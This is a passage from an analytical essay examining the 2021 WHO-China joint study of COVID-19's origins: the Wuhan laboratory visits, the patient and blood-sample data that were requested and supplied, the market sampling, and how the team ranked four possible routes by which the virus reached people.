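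Shi Zhengli then gave a long scientific report. Her group had collected about 19,000 samples and found coronaviruses in 13 per cent of them. It had grown only three SARS-like viruses in culture, none of them closely related to the one behind COVID-19. Since 2015 it had also made hybrid viruses, putting the spike protein of one bat coronavirus onto the body of another to see whether the result could attach to ACE2, the molecule through which SARS-like viruses enter human cells. It had acquired mice that carry ACE2 in 2016 and begun experiments with such a hybrid in 2018, but had not finished them before the outbreak. The group had stored all its samples but not yet examined every one, so even an honest account of its known viruses could have missed others in the stored samples.

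The record doesn't give the biosafety level at which the group did these experiments. It describes a tour of only the level-4 laboratory, though Daszak's slides show that the WIV also had laboratories at levels 2 and 3. A researcher was more likely to catch a virus in those than in the level-4 laboratory, which was the most impressive part of the institute.

The visitors asked about most of the suspicions then in circulation. The table sorts the answers by what stood behind them.

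| Subject | What WIV staff told the visitors | What the record shows behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff illness | No unusual respiratory infections "in the previous year" and no case of COVID-19 | A spoken answer |
| Blood tests on all staff | Every antibody test was negative | A spoken answer about the institute's own tests |
| Blood tests on Shi's group | Samples stored in April 2019 and March 2020 were negative | A spoken answer about the institute's own tests |
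| Offline database | A spreadsheet, kept offline after more than 3,000 hacking attempts | A spoken answer |
| Mojiang mine | Miners who fell ill there probably had fungal infections | A spoken answer and a published addendum to a scientific paper |
| Audits | External auditors came every year and found no problems | A spoken answer |
| "Missing" former worker | An alumnus who had graduated in 2015, now healthy and working in another province | A spoken answer |
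| Level-4 laboratory | Accredited in 2017 and operating since 2018 | A talk, a tour and a poster |

The record contains no independent test of any answer. The only documents it mentions at the site are the staff's own presentations and the poster. Ben Embarek later confirmed to the Danish broadcaster TV2 that the team "did not get to look at laboratory books or documents", according to the Washington Examiner's *WHO leader says Chinese pressure shaped conclusions on lab leak*. WHO at first complained that TV2's English article had mistranslated him, then told the Examiner that the Danish original quoted him accurately.

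A denial by a laboratory's directors is weak evidence that no accident happened, because they would also deny an accident they were hiding or had never heard of.

**Illness.** The phrase "the previous year" leaves the critical months unclear, since in February 2021 it most naturally means 2020. Staff described daily symptom reporting, but this began only after the outbreak. When someone asked about influenza in October and November 2019, Yuan answered with a study of patients at a Wuhan hospital. It had found no trace of the new virus in samples from December 2019, and four patients with both influenza and the new virus among 700 samples from January 2020. The annex states twice that these people were not WIV staff. But Daszak put "Illnesses (4/700 during COVID; no cases in Zhengli's group)" on a slide under the heading of the WIV, which a reader would naturally take to mean four sick employees.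 Either he misheard or he shortened his notes too far. The annex is also a set of notes taken through interpreters, as a disclaimer warns, and nobody attached a sickness register that could settle the matter.

The answer about blood samples would have been the easiest for outsiders to check. Most people still have antibodies some months after an infection, so blood taken in March 2020 would probably reveal a researcher who had caught the virus the previous autumn, and the samples from April 2019 would provide a baseline. The WIV said that Shi's group had no staff turnover, so nobody should have been missing from the 2020 samples.

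An outside check would have been fairly simple. The WIV could have handed over part of each sample under a code number, with a staff list so that the visitors could check that none were missing. A laboratory run by neither side could have tested the samples alongside others known to be positive or negative, and used DNA to confirm that each tube came from the right person. Negative results would have been good evidence for the WIV. They would have left out other teams, cleaners and field assistants, but covered the research group that handled bat coronaviruses. The record of the visit contains no request for the samples and no offer of them.

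The claim that all WIV staff were negative also needed figures. If 3 per cent of Wuhan's residents had antibodies after the first wave (an illustrative figure) and WIV staff ran the same risk as other residents, a group of 30 staff would have about a 40 per cent chance of containing no positives, and a group of 300 about a one in 10,000 chance. A clean result for a whole institute is a reason to ask how many people the WIV tested, when and with which test, and the record gives none of these details. It is not proof of concealment, because virologists may well have been more careful than their neighbours and cheap antibody tests miss some infections. Staff also described the routine in two ways, with blood stored once a year in one passage and tested twice a year in another.

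The January workplan listed access to databases of virus holdings and genetic sequences for China's research on SARS-like coronaviruses, and noted that the existing ones were publicly available. The WIV's spreadsheet was not public. A questioner at Chatham House said it had been removed in September 2019. Daszak replied that he had raised the matter at the institute in front of both teams, and that he found the explanation about hackers "absolutely reasonable". He said the team had not asked to see the data because EcoHealth had taken part in much of the work, so "we do basically know what's in those databases". According to him, they held nothing closer to the pandemic virus than RaTG13, a bat virus that the WIV had already described in print.

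The risk of hacking is a good reason to take a spreadsheet off a public website, but not to withhold a copy from visitors in the same room. Daszak's ties did harm here because he vouched for his collaborators' data and the team had no copy to check his assurance against. He may have been correct, but his knowledge of the WIV's work was limited, since EcoHealth later claimed, according to U.S. Right to Know, that it had no access to its Wuhan partner's laboratory notebooks.

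Some of the men who cleared bat droppings from a mine in Mojiang, in the southern province of Yunnan, had fallen ill and died. The case drew attention because Shi's group later found RaTG13 there. Shi told the visitors that doctors had sent her samples after about three months of illness, and that her team went to the mine about seven times between 2012 and 2015. The annex is unclear about whether the later samples contained any sequence related to the pandemic virus. According to one sentence, none did. According to the next, none was closer to the virus than RaTG13, which implies that some were related. The annex also reports that the WIV thought a fungal infection was the more likely explanation for the miners' illness, while Daszak noted "inconclusive" pathology. Shi could at least refer to a published text, the addendum to her article in Nature.

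The visitors asked whether anyone had audited the laboratory in response to the accusations. Staff said that external audits took place every year. A routine audit tests whether a laboratory follows its procedures, so it might not detect one infected researcher. The annex doesn't name the auditors or give the date of the last audit before the outbreak.

Ben Embarek was nonetheless proud of the annex and called it "four golden pages", because it was the only place where the Chinese side discussed the laboratory question. The annex is useful in one respect, because it records specific claims by the WIV about dates, blood samples and viruses, which an investigator with access to the freezers could test.

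### The disease-control laboratories

Two days before the WIV visit, the team spent a morning at the Hubei CDC and an afternoon at the Wuhan CDC. The visits were useful for working out who had done what in the last days of December 2019. Officials from the national, provincial, city and district centres met for the first time since the pandemic began. WHO's site report covers the laboratories' own staff in a few lines. The Hubei CDC, which had several level-2 laboratories and one at level 3, reported negative antibody tests for all its laboratory workers. A district centre reported that its laboratory workers had all tested negative by PCR in June 2020. PCR tests detect current infections, so those results show little about whether the workers had been infected the previous winter.

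The Wuhan CDC had a level-2 laboratory, and one of its employees had antibodies to the virus. The centre said this person had been infected within a family cluster and that everyone else had tested negative.

The family explanation is plausible, because by early 2020 the virus was spreading through households all over the city. But the site report doesn't say when the employee was infected or in what order the relatives fell ill, so the employee could just as easily have infected the family. The centre kept no blood from its staff, so nobody could later estimate when the infection took place. The WIV, which did have stored blood, reported no infections.

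Ben Embarek worried more about the Wuhan CDC than about the WIV. In January, on a conference call that TV2 filmed, he said that "what is more concerning to me is the other lab", the Associated Press reported. That laboratory is about 500 metres from the Huanan market, and he thought it might have handled coronaviruses with less expertise or care. When he asked how old the laboratory was, its managers said they had moved in on 2 December 2019, about when the first known patients fell ill. He told TV2 that moving a laboratory is disruptive. The centre had last published on bats in 2013, but he did not think this proved that it had stopped working with them.

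The site report for 1 February mentions neither bats nor the move. The main WHO report lists the move among the arguments for a laboratory incident. It counters with the centre's assurances that the move had caused no disruption or accident and that the centre had not stored or worked on coronaviruses or other bat viruses before the outbreak. As at the WIV, the answers came from the institution under suspicion, with no inventory or moving log to support them.

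The main report also gives a general claim about laboratory staff as one of its grounds for calling a laboratory incident extremely unlikely. It says that all of "the three laboratories in Wuhan" doing coronavirus diagnosis, virus isolation or vaccine work had well-managed facilities at biosafety level 3 or 4. It adds that they had recorded no illness resembling COVID-19 among staff in the weeks and months before December 2019 and had found no antibodies to the virus in their workers.

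The report doesn't name the three laboratories. Koopmans told Chatham House that the team had visited "the three laboratories that have been actively working", including the WIV and the one close to the market. On her account, then, the Wuhan CDC is one of the three. But the team's own site report describes a level 2 laboratory at the Wuhan CDC and an employee there with antibodies, which conflicts with two parts of the claim. Perhaps the claim refers to a different third laboratory, since the main report discusses the Wuhan CDC separately in the next sentences. If so, the reassuring claim leaves out the laboratory nearest the market, and the itinerary lists no visit to another virus laboratory that would take its place.

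The mistake, if it is one, doesn't make an accident at the Wuhan CDC likely, because one infected employee is weak evidence of an accident in a city with a large epidemic. But a reader of the main report would conclude that screening had found no infected laboratory workers, and would learn only from the annexes that it had found one. None of the team's 34 members corrected the discrepancy before publication, although they included a Wuhan CDC official and the team had visited the centre eight days before the press conference.

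### How the visitors judged their hosts

Most of the members who spoke in public spoke warmly about their treatment. The China Project's *WHO in Wuhan* collected several of their reactions to a New York Times article about data that China had refused to share. Daszak wrote that he had found "trust & openness" among his Chinese counterparts, and Thea Fischer, the Danish epidemiologist who led the international side of the epidemiology group, wrote that the two teams had a good relationship. Koopmans told Chatham House that she was pleasantly surprised by the amount of work behind the data. Watson said he had been "shown a very great deal" and was not at all disappointed.

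These are first-hand accounts from experienced people, and critics who treat the whole visit as staged have to explain them. The hosts answered awkward questions about the WIV, although the terms did not require them to discuss it, and produced new analyses when the visitors asked for them. But the visitors mostly praised the hosts' manner and effort, and they could find their colleagues frank without having checked what they were told.

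Koopmans and Watson stressed that the study had never been an inspection. Koopmans said the team had discussed research, routine testing and staff health with each laboratory and had found nothing to follow up. She added that anyone with other evidence should send it to WHO, because the team could not work from speculation. That rule is fair for scientists reviewing a field of research, but it suits an accident inquiry less well, because the laboratory is likely to hold most of the evidence and a team will rarely find leads in records it does not request.

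Daszak argued at the webinar that whether anyone can rule out a leak depends on how far they believe the scientists in Wuhan, and that people who assume everything they hear there is false will never be satisfied. This is true of spoken answers, but coded blood samples, freezer inventories and dated notebooks would have needed less trust. Faking them takes more work and more accomplices, and the fakes may contradict each other.

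Other governments might not have been better hosts. The epidemiologist David Heymann, another speaker at the webinar, asked how many countries would let in a team like this. Koopmans thought even the Netherlands would not have welcomed one during its outbreaks of bird flu and Q fever, and she doubted that the US disease-control agency would readily show outsiders all its data. She wanted the World Health Assembly to make such reviews routine after every outbreak, so that governments would no longer see them as a punishment.

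## Patient records, blood and market samples: what was asked for and what was given

The laboratory visits produced mostly spoken answers, but on patients, blood and the market the visitors had figures, nearly all gathered by Chinese teams. Koopmans told Chatham House that about 1,000 people had prepared the data, including staff from the local, provincial and national CDCs. According to WHO, the joint report describes the methods and results "as presented by" the Chinese researchers. The visitors suggested further analyses, and Watson said the team saw some of these during the visit and hoped to see others later.

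Much of the work was very recent, and the visitors reviewed some results within days or weeks of their being produced. The terms of July 2020 had called for a search of hospital records, but Wuhan's hospitals did not make their first search until January 2021, and it covered December 2019. The two sides then agreed to look at October, November and early December instead, and the joint workplan still listed the search as "ongoing" on 21 January. Tongji Hospital in Wuhan tested its stored plasma also in January.

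The table sets the studies in the terms against the results in the joint report.

| Study promised in July 2020 | What the joint report contained | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital records from before December 2019 | A review of 76,253 illnesses, with 92 possible cases and no confirmed ones | Done, with strict criteria |
| Trends in respiratory disease | Influenza-like illness at two Wuhan hospitals; severe illness at one hospital in Hubei, outside Wuhan | Partly done |
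| Death registers | Weekly deaths for the whole of Wuhan and a fifth of Hubei's population | Done |
| Interviews with the first patients | Summary tables on 174 patients, without the interview records | Partly done |
| Serology on stored blood | 2,051 research samples, 479 of them from Wuhan, and no blood-bank donations | Partly done |
| Comparison of patients with a random sample of residents | A comparison among traders at the Huanan market only | Not done |
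| Map of the Huanan market's stalls and goods | A map and an inventory of 678 businesses, from official records | Done |
| Supply chains and animal sampling | A list of source provinces and countries; tests at suppliers in Hubei | Partly done |
| Frozen sewage from before December 2019 | No results | Not done |

The missing comparison with residents weakens several of the other results. For example, 29 of the 110 patients who could answer the question had handled chilled or frozen goods, but the report has no comparable figure for healthy residents.

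The study of death registers was the best of the finished studies. Deaths in Wuhan did not rise above their normal level until the week of 15 to 21 January 2020. The median time from falling ill to death was 17 days among patients who died, so the virus must have been widespread by the first week of January. For the last months of 2019, the analysts found three excess deaths in scattered districts, about what chance would produce. But a few hundred infections would not noticeably raise the number of deaths in a city of 11 million.

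Pharmacies supplied their sales figures for fever, cold and cough medicines, but the report shows only one total for September to December of each year, which is too coarse to reveal a surge lasting two weeks. The team therefore recommended repeating the exercise with weekly figures. It also recommended a further look at the clinics that had served the 9,308 participants in the Military World Games, held in Wuhan in October 2019, because it had not evaluated the clinics' records.

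### The 174 patients

China's disease-reporting system recorded 174 COVID-19 patients who had fallen ill in December 2019. Laboratory tests confirmed 100 cases, and doctors diagnosed the other 74 from symptoms and scans. The international team asked for the line list, but Dwyer told Reuters that the Chinese side had provided only a summary (Inquirer News, *China refused to provide WHO team with raw data*, 2021). He called line lists "standard practice for an outbreak investigation" and said that the team had kept asking. He did not know whether the reason was politics, lack of time or something else.

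Newspapers reported the dispute in mid-February 2021. According to CTV News, investigators told The Wall Street Journal about heated exchanges over the lack of detail, and The New York Times reported shouting. Several of Dwyer's colleagues objected. The China Project quoted Thea Fischer as saying that The New York Times had "intendedly twisted" what scientists told it, and Ben Embarek as calling the argument "a standard scientific debate". Daszak wrote that he would have said no if the newspaper had asked him directly whether China refused to hand over data.

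Most of these statements are compatible. Dwyer said that the team had asked for a particular table and not received it, while Fischer and Ben Embarek objected mainly to how the newspaper had described the mood. Only Daszak contradicted Dwyer on the substance, and he led the group on animals, not the one on patients. The joint report supports Dwyer up to a point. Its chapter on the patients states that the joint team had not yet analysed the detailed data on market-linked cases in depth, and recommends a full joint review of all 174 patients. Dwyer had expected the report to mention the problem of access, but the chapter gives the reason as the "limited time available", in wording that both halves of the team had to accept.

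Liang Wannian, who led the Chinese side, said in March 2021 that Chinese law did not allow the visitors to copy or take away some of the data, but that the two sides had looked at it together in Wuhan. WHO's published annexes partly support his account. They describe seven small clusters, with 15 patients in all, and include a note that the joint team had seen personal details and left them out to protect privacy.

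A table of 174 people from one outbreak raises a real privacy concern, since an age, a district and a job may be enough to identify someone. But the hosts could have replaced ages with age bands and addresses with districts, and the table would have kept most of its value. The annexes themselves give the ages, marriages, dates of illness and shopping habits of the 15 clustered patients, and the editors left in two surnames. Showing the data on a screen is also a poor substitute for providing a copy, because an epidemiologist usually finds errors by sorting and recounting the rows, often weeks later, when a second result doesn't match the first.

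### What a line list would have settled

The published summaries contain several mismatches of this kind. In a passage on where the patients lived, the annex on early cases lists 51 patients linked to the Huanan market, 113 without a link and six unknown, which add up to 170, not 174. A few pages later, the same annex gives 55 linked patients out of the 168 whose history was known. The annex on the market outbreak also uses 55, which brings the total to 174.

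The simplest explanation is a typing error, 51 for 55. But 51 and 113 also add up to 164, the number of patients who lived in Wuhan, so the passage may count only Wuhan residents. The ten patients from other cities would then be four with a market link and six whose history was unknown. Both readings fit the published figures, and anyone with the line list could quickly check which is right.

There are other loose ends:

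- The row on travel gives 15 patients who had travelled and 144 who had not, out of a total of 154.
- One passage dates the first market-linked illness to 11 December, but the table of the five earliest market patients starts on 12 December. The missing patient may be one of two people who had only met someone from the market. The annex doesn't say.
- The WHO terms of July 2020 gave 124 confirmed cases for December 2019. The joint report has 100 confirmed by laboratories and 74 diagnosed by doctors. The definitions may have changed, but the main report does not reconcile the figures.

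None of these would overturn a conclusion. A more important problem is in the main report's summary, which says that many early patients had links to the Huanan market but that "a similar number" had links to other markets. In total, 47 patients had visited only the Huanan market, 38 had visited only other markets and eight had visited both. But according to the annex on the market outbreak, the 29 of the 38 whose market was known had been to 27 different ones. The patient with the earliest recorded illness counts as exposed to a market because he had shopped at a supermarket more than 20 kilometres from Huanan. A reader of the summary would not learn that 55 patients were linked to one place while the others were scattered across the city's shops.

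The line list would also have helped test the opposite suspicion, that doctors found many market patients because they were looking for them. For a few days in January 2020, China's definition of a case included exposure to the Huanan market. Doctors following it would have missed patients with the same pneumonia and no link to the market, which would make the market look more important than it was. With a column showing how and when each patient was identified, an outsider could exclude those found under that definition and check whether the cluster remained.

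The date of the first illness was also open to dispute. The joint report puts it at 8 December, in the man who had used the distant supermarket. In November 2021 the biologist Michael Worobey used hospital records and an interview with the patient to argue in the journal Science that the man had a dental problem on 8 December and developed COVID-19 symptoms only on the 16th. If so, the earliest known patients were people with links to the market. The South China Morning Post had already reported that unpublished government data included a case in Hubei as early as 17 November 2019. The joint report's chapter on the patients does not mention that case.

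The chapter covers three patients whose illnesses earlier publications had dated to 1, 2 and 7 December. Chinese experts removed all three after reviewing their records. The reasons look sound for two. The woman who fell ill on 2 December had a blood clot and then pneumonia, and tested negative throughout a hospital stay that lasted until mid-February. The man who fell ill on 7 December had antibodies to another cause of pneumonia, and none to the new virus the following April. The decision on the 1 December patient is less certain. That patient had a minor respiratory illness in early December and a confirmed infection from the 26th. The experts treated these as separate illnesses, partly because the first had responded to antibiotics, but a mild viral infection also clears up while a patient is taking antibiotics.

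The visitors did better with virus genomes. The group led by Koopmans linked the early genomes to dates of illness in the national register, and re-analysed raw sequence data where laboratories had published conflicting versions. The epidemiologists wanted to do similar checks on the patient data.

### The search for earlier patients

To find out whether the virus had been spreading before December, 233 Wuhan hospitals and health centres searched their records from 1 October to 10 December 2019 for fever, influenza-like illness, acute respiratory illness and unspecified pneumonia. They found 76,253 episodes. Each institution judged its own patients and passed on those who might have had COVID-19, 92 in total. A panel of six specialists reviewed these cases and rejected them all.

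About one episode in 830 got through the first stage, and the criteria in the annex help to explain why. They used three clinical signs: symptoms, a typical pattern on a lung scan, and normal or low white blood cell counts. A patient with a history suggesting exposure needed two of these. Most of the qualifying histories involved contact with a known case or with a community that had reported one, and in October 2019 there were neither. The only history a patient could have had then was membership of a small cluster of people with fever or a cough. Everyone else needed all three signs, or two signs and a positive test for IgM, an early type of antibody that usually fades within months. Someone with a bad cough whom the doctor sent home without a scan could hardly qualify. The joint report concedes that the strict criteria may have hidden groups of milder cases.

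In its workplan, the team had also asked for an account of the method. According to The New York Times, team members were frustrated by the Chinese side's reluctance to explain how it had gathered the data. The joint report describes the method, but only two hospitals explained their procedure in detail. The team recommended a further review of how the institutions had made their selections.

As a second check, the Chinese side obtained blood from 67 of the 92 patients in January 2021, and all tested negative for antibodies. The other 25 had died, refused or could not be found. The blood was taken 13 to 15 months after the patients fell ill, and antibodies decline over time.

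The table estimates the chance that those tests would have missed every infection. If antibodies remain detectable in a share q of infected people after that time, and k of the people tested had really been infected, the chance that all k test negative is (1 − q)^k. WHO gives no value for q, so the table uses two assumed values, 0.7 and 0.4. The columns marked "all 92" allow for the people who gave no blood sample. They assume that the k infected people were scattered at random among the 92, of whom 73 per cent gave a sample, so each infected person had a chance of roughly 1 − 0.73q of going undetected.

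| Number infected (k) | q = 0.7, all tested | q = 0.7, all 92 | q = 0.4, all tested | q = 0.4, all 92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 49% | 60% | 71% |
| 3 | 3% | 12% | 22% | 36% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 3% | 8% | 18% |

The tests make it unlikely that ten or more of the 92 had COVID-19. They are weak evidence against one or two cases, which is about as many as a search might find in the first weeks of an outbreak. The calculation also assumes that any cases were scattered randomly among the 92. That is generous, because people who had died could not give blood, and a patient with severe COVID-19 was more likely than most to have died. The calculation does not cover the other 76,161 episodes, because nobody drew blood from those patients for this study.

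Two further results support the Chinese side's conclusion that there was no large hidden outbreak. The 92 illnesses were spread evenly over the ten weeks, whereas a growing epidemic would have produced more towards the end. Laboratories also retested 658 stored respiratory samples, taken between October and December 2019 from Wuhan patients with influenza-like illness, and found no SARS-CoV-2. In the first three weeks of January 2020, the same type of surveillance found the virus in nine of 45 adults, so it could detect the virus once it was common. With only about 20 samples a week, though, it would probably have missed a small outbreak. The joint report similarly calls substantial spread in October and November unlikely but does not exclude a few early infections.

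### The blood bank

Testing blood stored in 2019 would have avoided the problem of fading antibodies. The Chinese side tested 2,051 plasma and serum samples from hospital research collections, and all were negative. But 1,702 came from patients with gynaecological cancer, who may have had less contact with markets than other people, and only 479 came from Wuhan.

Even a perfectly representative sample of 479 people would have been too small. If a share p of residents had antibodies, the chance of finding none in n people is (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. For 479 people, that share is 0.6 per cent, or nearly 70,000 residents of Wuhan, so finding no antibodies would be compatible with any outbreak smaller than that.

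The Wuhan Blood Centre had a much larger collection. It received about 200,000 donations a year and kept roughly half a millilitre from each for two years, under national rules on storage, privacy and retesting in disputes. When its director met the visitors in February 2021, the centre had not yet tested its donations from late 2019 for antibodies, although the oldest relevant samples would reach the two-year limit that September. The joint team recommended a collaborative study of donations from September to December 2019, extending to earlier months until two in a row showed no antibodies.

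The centre had the equipment for such a study and had already published antibody results for donations from January to April 2020, with 2.2 per cent positive in Wuhan. According to Johns Hopkins' *Severe acute respiratory syndrome coronavirus 2 RNA detected in blood donations*, it also retrospectively tested 4,995 stored donations from 1 December 2019 to 22 January 2020 for the virus's genetic material. That was a safety check on blood for patients, so the rules may have treated it differently from research, but it shows that staff could retrieve and test the samples.

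While setting up its new advisory group, WHO continued to call for raw data on the earliest cases and blood from potential cases in 2019 to be included in the next studies, Health Policy Watch reported. Chang, Zhao and colleagues eventually published the blood-bank study in a journal as *Serosurvey for SARS-CoV-2 among blood donors in Wuhan, China* (2023). They obtained all 88,517 samples that 76,844 people had donated between September and December 2019, tested the 43,850 suitable samples, from 32,484 donors, and found no donors with confirmed antibodies to the virus.

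This is the strongest evidence from any of the blood studies. By the same rule as before, finding no positives among 32,484 donors puts the upper limit at about one infected person in 11,000, or roughly 1,000 people in Wuhan, if donors resembled other residents and the test missed no infections. The limit for any single month is higher because the donations were spread over four months. The result makes it much less likely that the virus was circulating widely in Wuhan in September or October.

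The blood donor study is much less useful for working out how the outbreak began. The joint team's genetic estimates mostly put the common ancestor of the known viruses between mid-November and early December. Few people would then have been infected by the end of November, and antibodies take a week or more to appear, so donors would probably have tested negative whether the first infection happened in a market or a laboratory. The study also lacked the outside partner that the joint team had wanted, and none of the team's international members co-wrote it.

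### The market samples

Staff from China's national CDC began taking samples at the Huanan market early on 1 January 2020, hours after it closed, and went in about 30 times before the final clean-up on 2 March. Daszak told Chatham House that the staff had worked in horrific conditions, swabbing sewage and rotting carcasses, and that there was "not much more you could have done" in an abandoned market. By working quickly, they preserved evidence that would otherwise have been gone within weeks.

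They tested 923 environmental samples and found the virus in 73. The joint report's summary lists all 923 as coming from the Huanan market, but its detailed table shows that 81 came from other markets and from sewerage wells in the neighbourhood. The other 842, of which 69 were positive, came from the market, its drains and its warehouses. These numbers match those in the July terms. Among the larger groups of samples, those from the drains had by far the highest positive rate, with 24 of 110.

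The positive samples show that the virus was all over the market, especially its western side, but not how it arrived. Staff grew live virus from three samples, and its genome was more than 99.9 per cent identical to that of the virus from patients. According to the joint report, this suggested that infected people had contaminated the surfaces. But if an animal had infected those people a few weeks earlier, its virus would have had almost the same genome.

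The pattern of positive stalls also depends on where staff took samples. They concentrated on stalls with known patients and the blocks around them, but also targeted sellers of livestock, poultry and farmed wildlife. They sampled 134 of the 678 businesses, about a fifth, including nine of the ten that sold wild or farmed wild animals. One of those nine was positive, but with so few stalls, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly half.

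None of the 457 samples, taken from 188 animals, tested positive. Of those animals, 45 were cats, dogs, mice and a weasel, mostly strays or animals caught around the market, and 40 were snakes. The animals that had been for sale were frozen or chilled stock, and the listed sources included no live animals from the stalls. Rabbits and hares were the largest group of mammals, with 52. There were only six badgers, which staff had identified by eye, and six bamboo rats. If one in ten badgers at the market had been infected, testing six would have missed the infection more than half the time.

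The species missing from the samples matter more. The July terms listed chipmunks, foxes and "racoons" among the live wild animals on sale in late December 2019, but none of the three appears among the animals sampled. In the English text, "racoons" may refer to raccoon dogs, which catch the virus easily and pass it on, according to the joint report's annex. The Chinese side's antibody survey of 35 animal species elsewhere did not include raccoon dogs either.

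Unlike the July terms, the joint report does not list live mammals among the animals sold at the market, and it does not explain the difference. Citing sales records, it lists snakes, salamanders and crocodiles as the only animals sold alive, and says the team found "no verified reports" of live mammals around 2019. It mentions a photograph, but dates it to 2014. Daszak said the hosts repeatedly told the visitors that the market sold no live mammals. Sales books, supplier invoices or the sequence data from the swabs might have shown which list was right, but the genetic data from the market surfaced only in 2023.

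In early 2020, nobody tested the market's chilled and frozen goods apart from frozen wildlife. During the visit, between 4 and 6 February 2021, staff took 1,055 samples from imported goods from late 2019 that were still in Wuhan's cold stores, and all tested negative. The staff found no Chinese frozen products from that period to test.

Beyond the market, more than 80,000 animal samples from across China yielded no positives. Koopmans found this impressive, noting that researchers had identified camels as the source of MERS, another coronavirus disease, with a fraction of the effort. The total is less informative than its size suggests. Nearly half the samples came from livestock and poultry, largely pigs, cattle and chickens, which the joint report describes as poor hosts for the virus. Of the wild animal samples, 27,000 dated from May to September 2020, long after the market had closed.

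The farms that had supplied the market were a better place to look. In February and March 2020 staff took 616 samples from suppliers in Hubei and tested them for current infection, but an animal infected in November would probably have cleared the virus by then. Sales records also pointed to farms in nine other provinces, including Yunnan, where researchers had found the closest known bat viruses. The report gives test results for wild animals in Yunnan but none for the farms there that had supplied the market. For Phase 2, it recommends tracing the suppliers, interviewing the farmers and testing their blood.

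## How the team ranked four possible origins

The studies had not shown where the virus came from, but the joint team still had to agree on what Phase 2 should look for. It compared four routes the virus could have taken to people: directly from its natural host, such as a bat; through an intermediate animal; on chilled or frozen goods; and through a laboratory incident. The team rated the likelihood of each route in words, and its rating of the laboratory route caused most of the later controversy.

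### A show of hands

The scale's five steps were "extremely unlikely", "unlikely", "possible", "likely" and "very likely". In the joint report published by WHO, the team called it an "arbitrary Likert opinion scale". Researchers using a Likert scale normally ask each person to pick a step, then look at how the answers are spread. The joint team published a single answer for each route, so readers cannot see the spread. It also attached no probabilities to the steps, so a member who put the chance of a laboratory incident at 3 per cent and a member who put it at one in a million could both have chosen "extremely unlikely".

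In Science's *Politics was always in the room* (2021), an interview after his return to Geneva, Ben Embarek says the team also considered using numbers from one to five, or colours, for its scale. He thought people should not put too much weight on the phrases it chose, because they were mainly meant to help the team plan future studies. But likelihood alone is a poor guide to what to study next. A study is worth doing if it could change people's minds at a reasonable cost, so an unlikely explanation that nobody has checked may deserve a study more than a likely one that researchers have already tested many times.

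The team voted on 8 February 2021 in a hotel conference room, according to The Wall Street Journal. The Chinese participants sat in rows on one side, facing the visitors. Members of both groups argued for and against each route, then voted by a show of hands. The vote on the laboratory route was unanimous. Daszak said he had waited until everyone else had given an opinion, because of his work with the WIV. Voting last kept his vote from influencing the others, but he still took part in judging his own collaborators.

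Ben Embarek described the process differently on the day the report came out. In WHO's *Press briefing by the international team studying the origins* (2021), he says the members reached every conclusion by consensus, "by arguing, by convincing each other". A reporter asked whether WHO had published the members' individual estimates, and he didn't answer that part of the question. A discussion followed by a unanimous vote fits both accounts, but the report's chapter on the four routes does not mention a vote or give a tally. Even the number of voters is uncertain. The team officially had 17 international members, The Wall Street Journal counted 13 who flew into Wuhan, and U.S. Right to Know says ten international members voted alongside 17 Chinese scientists.

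Agreement among 34 experts is strong evidence if each of them decided separately. In Wuhan the members voted in front of each other, and many on the Chinese side reported to a government that had already ruled out a laboratory accident. Ben Embarek told Science that there were between 30 and 60 Chinese colleagues, many of them not scientists. Team members told The Wall Street Journal that these included foreign-ministry officials, though the ministry said that none of its officials belonged to the expert group. A Chinese virologist who privately preferred "unlikely" to "extremely unlikely" would have had to show it in front of everyone in the room. Perhaps nobody did prefer it, but a secret ballot before the discussion, with the spread of answers published afterwards, would have taken a few minutes and shown whether anyone did.

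Ben Embarek argued at the briefing that a consensus made the report much stronger than two or three competing sets of views would have. The consensus made the report easier to act on, but it also hid how confident the outside experts were, which was what other governments most wanted to know.

### The four verdicts

The table gives the verdicts in the team's order, with the main arguments from the joint report.

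| Route | Verdict | Main arguments for | Main arguments against | Next step proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through an intermediate animal | Likely to very likely | It would explain the decades of evolution between the virus and its nearest known bat relatives; SARS and MERS passed through other animals; crowded farms raised susceptible species | Tests in China had found no infected animals; infected animals elsewhere had probably caught the virus from people | Surveys of farms, supply chains and people exposed to the animals |
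| Directly from the natural host | Possible to likely | Bats carry related viruses; some people in close contact with bats have antibodies to bat coronaviruses | The known bat viruses are too distant; people seldom meet bats; investigators found no sign of bats or pangolins at the Huanan market | Surveys of possible hosts and their human contacts in several countries |
| On chilled or frozen goods | Possible | Chinese laboratories isolated live virus from frozen packaging in 2020; the virus survives in the cold | There was no conclusive evidence of infection through food; the virus was not circulating widely in 2019 | Tests on leftover goods from December 2019; studies of later outbreaks |
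| Through a laboratory incident | Extremely unlikely | Accidents happen; the WIV had sequenced RaTG13; the Wuhan CDC had moved its laboratory on 2 December 2019 | No laboratory had a record of a close relative; laboratories reported healthy staff without antibodies | No Phase 2 study |

The team ranked the two animal routes first largely because most new human diseases start in animals, as did most of the coronaviruses that infect people. This is a good reason to put them at the top, and many scientists outside the team agreed. But the team treated negative results unevenly. Tens of thousands of negative animal tests hardly reduced its confidence in an intermediate host, because so many farms and species remained untested. Nobody had examined the laboratories' freezers or notebooks either, yet the team counted a few spoken denials as strong evidence against a laboratory origin.

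The verdicts are easier to read as grades of plausibility, because they cannot be probabilities in the ordinary sense. If "likely" means more probable than not, only one of four competing routes can be likely, but two of the team's verdicts extended to "likely" or higher. The routes also overlap. A frozen carcass from an infected farm animal belongs under both the second and third routes listed at the start of this section, and the team acknowledged that food could carry a virus that had come from an animal directly or through an intermediate host.

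### Frozen goods and laboratories compared

The team had no direct evidence for a cold-chain origin or for a laboratory incident, but it treated them very differently. It wrote that the probability of an animal reservoir contaminating cold-chain goods was "very low" and that infection through imported frozen products would have been "extraordinary" in 2019. It still called the cold-chain route "possible" and proposed several studies.

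In the Science interview, a few days after announcing the verdict, Ben Embarek said imported goods were "not a possible route of introduction" in 2019 because there were no outbreaks in food factories around the world then. Even in a year when such outbreaks were common, he said, China had found only a few dozen contaminated items among 1.4 million samples. He thought infected wild animals from Chinese farms were much more likely to have carried the virus into the Huanan market, and at WHO's March briefing he said frozen products from such animals were worth investigating.

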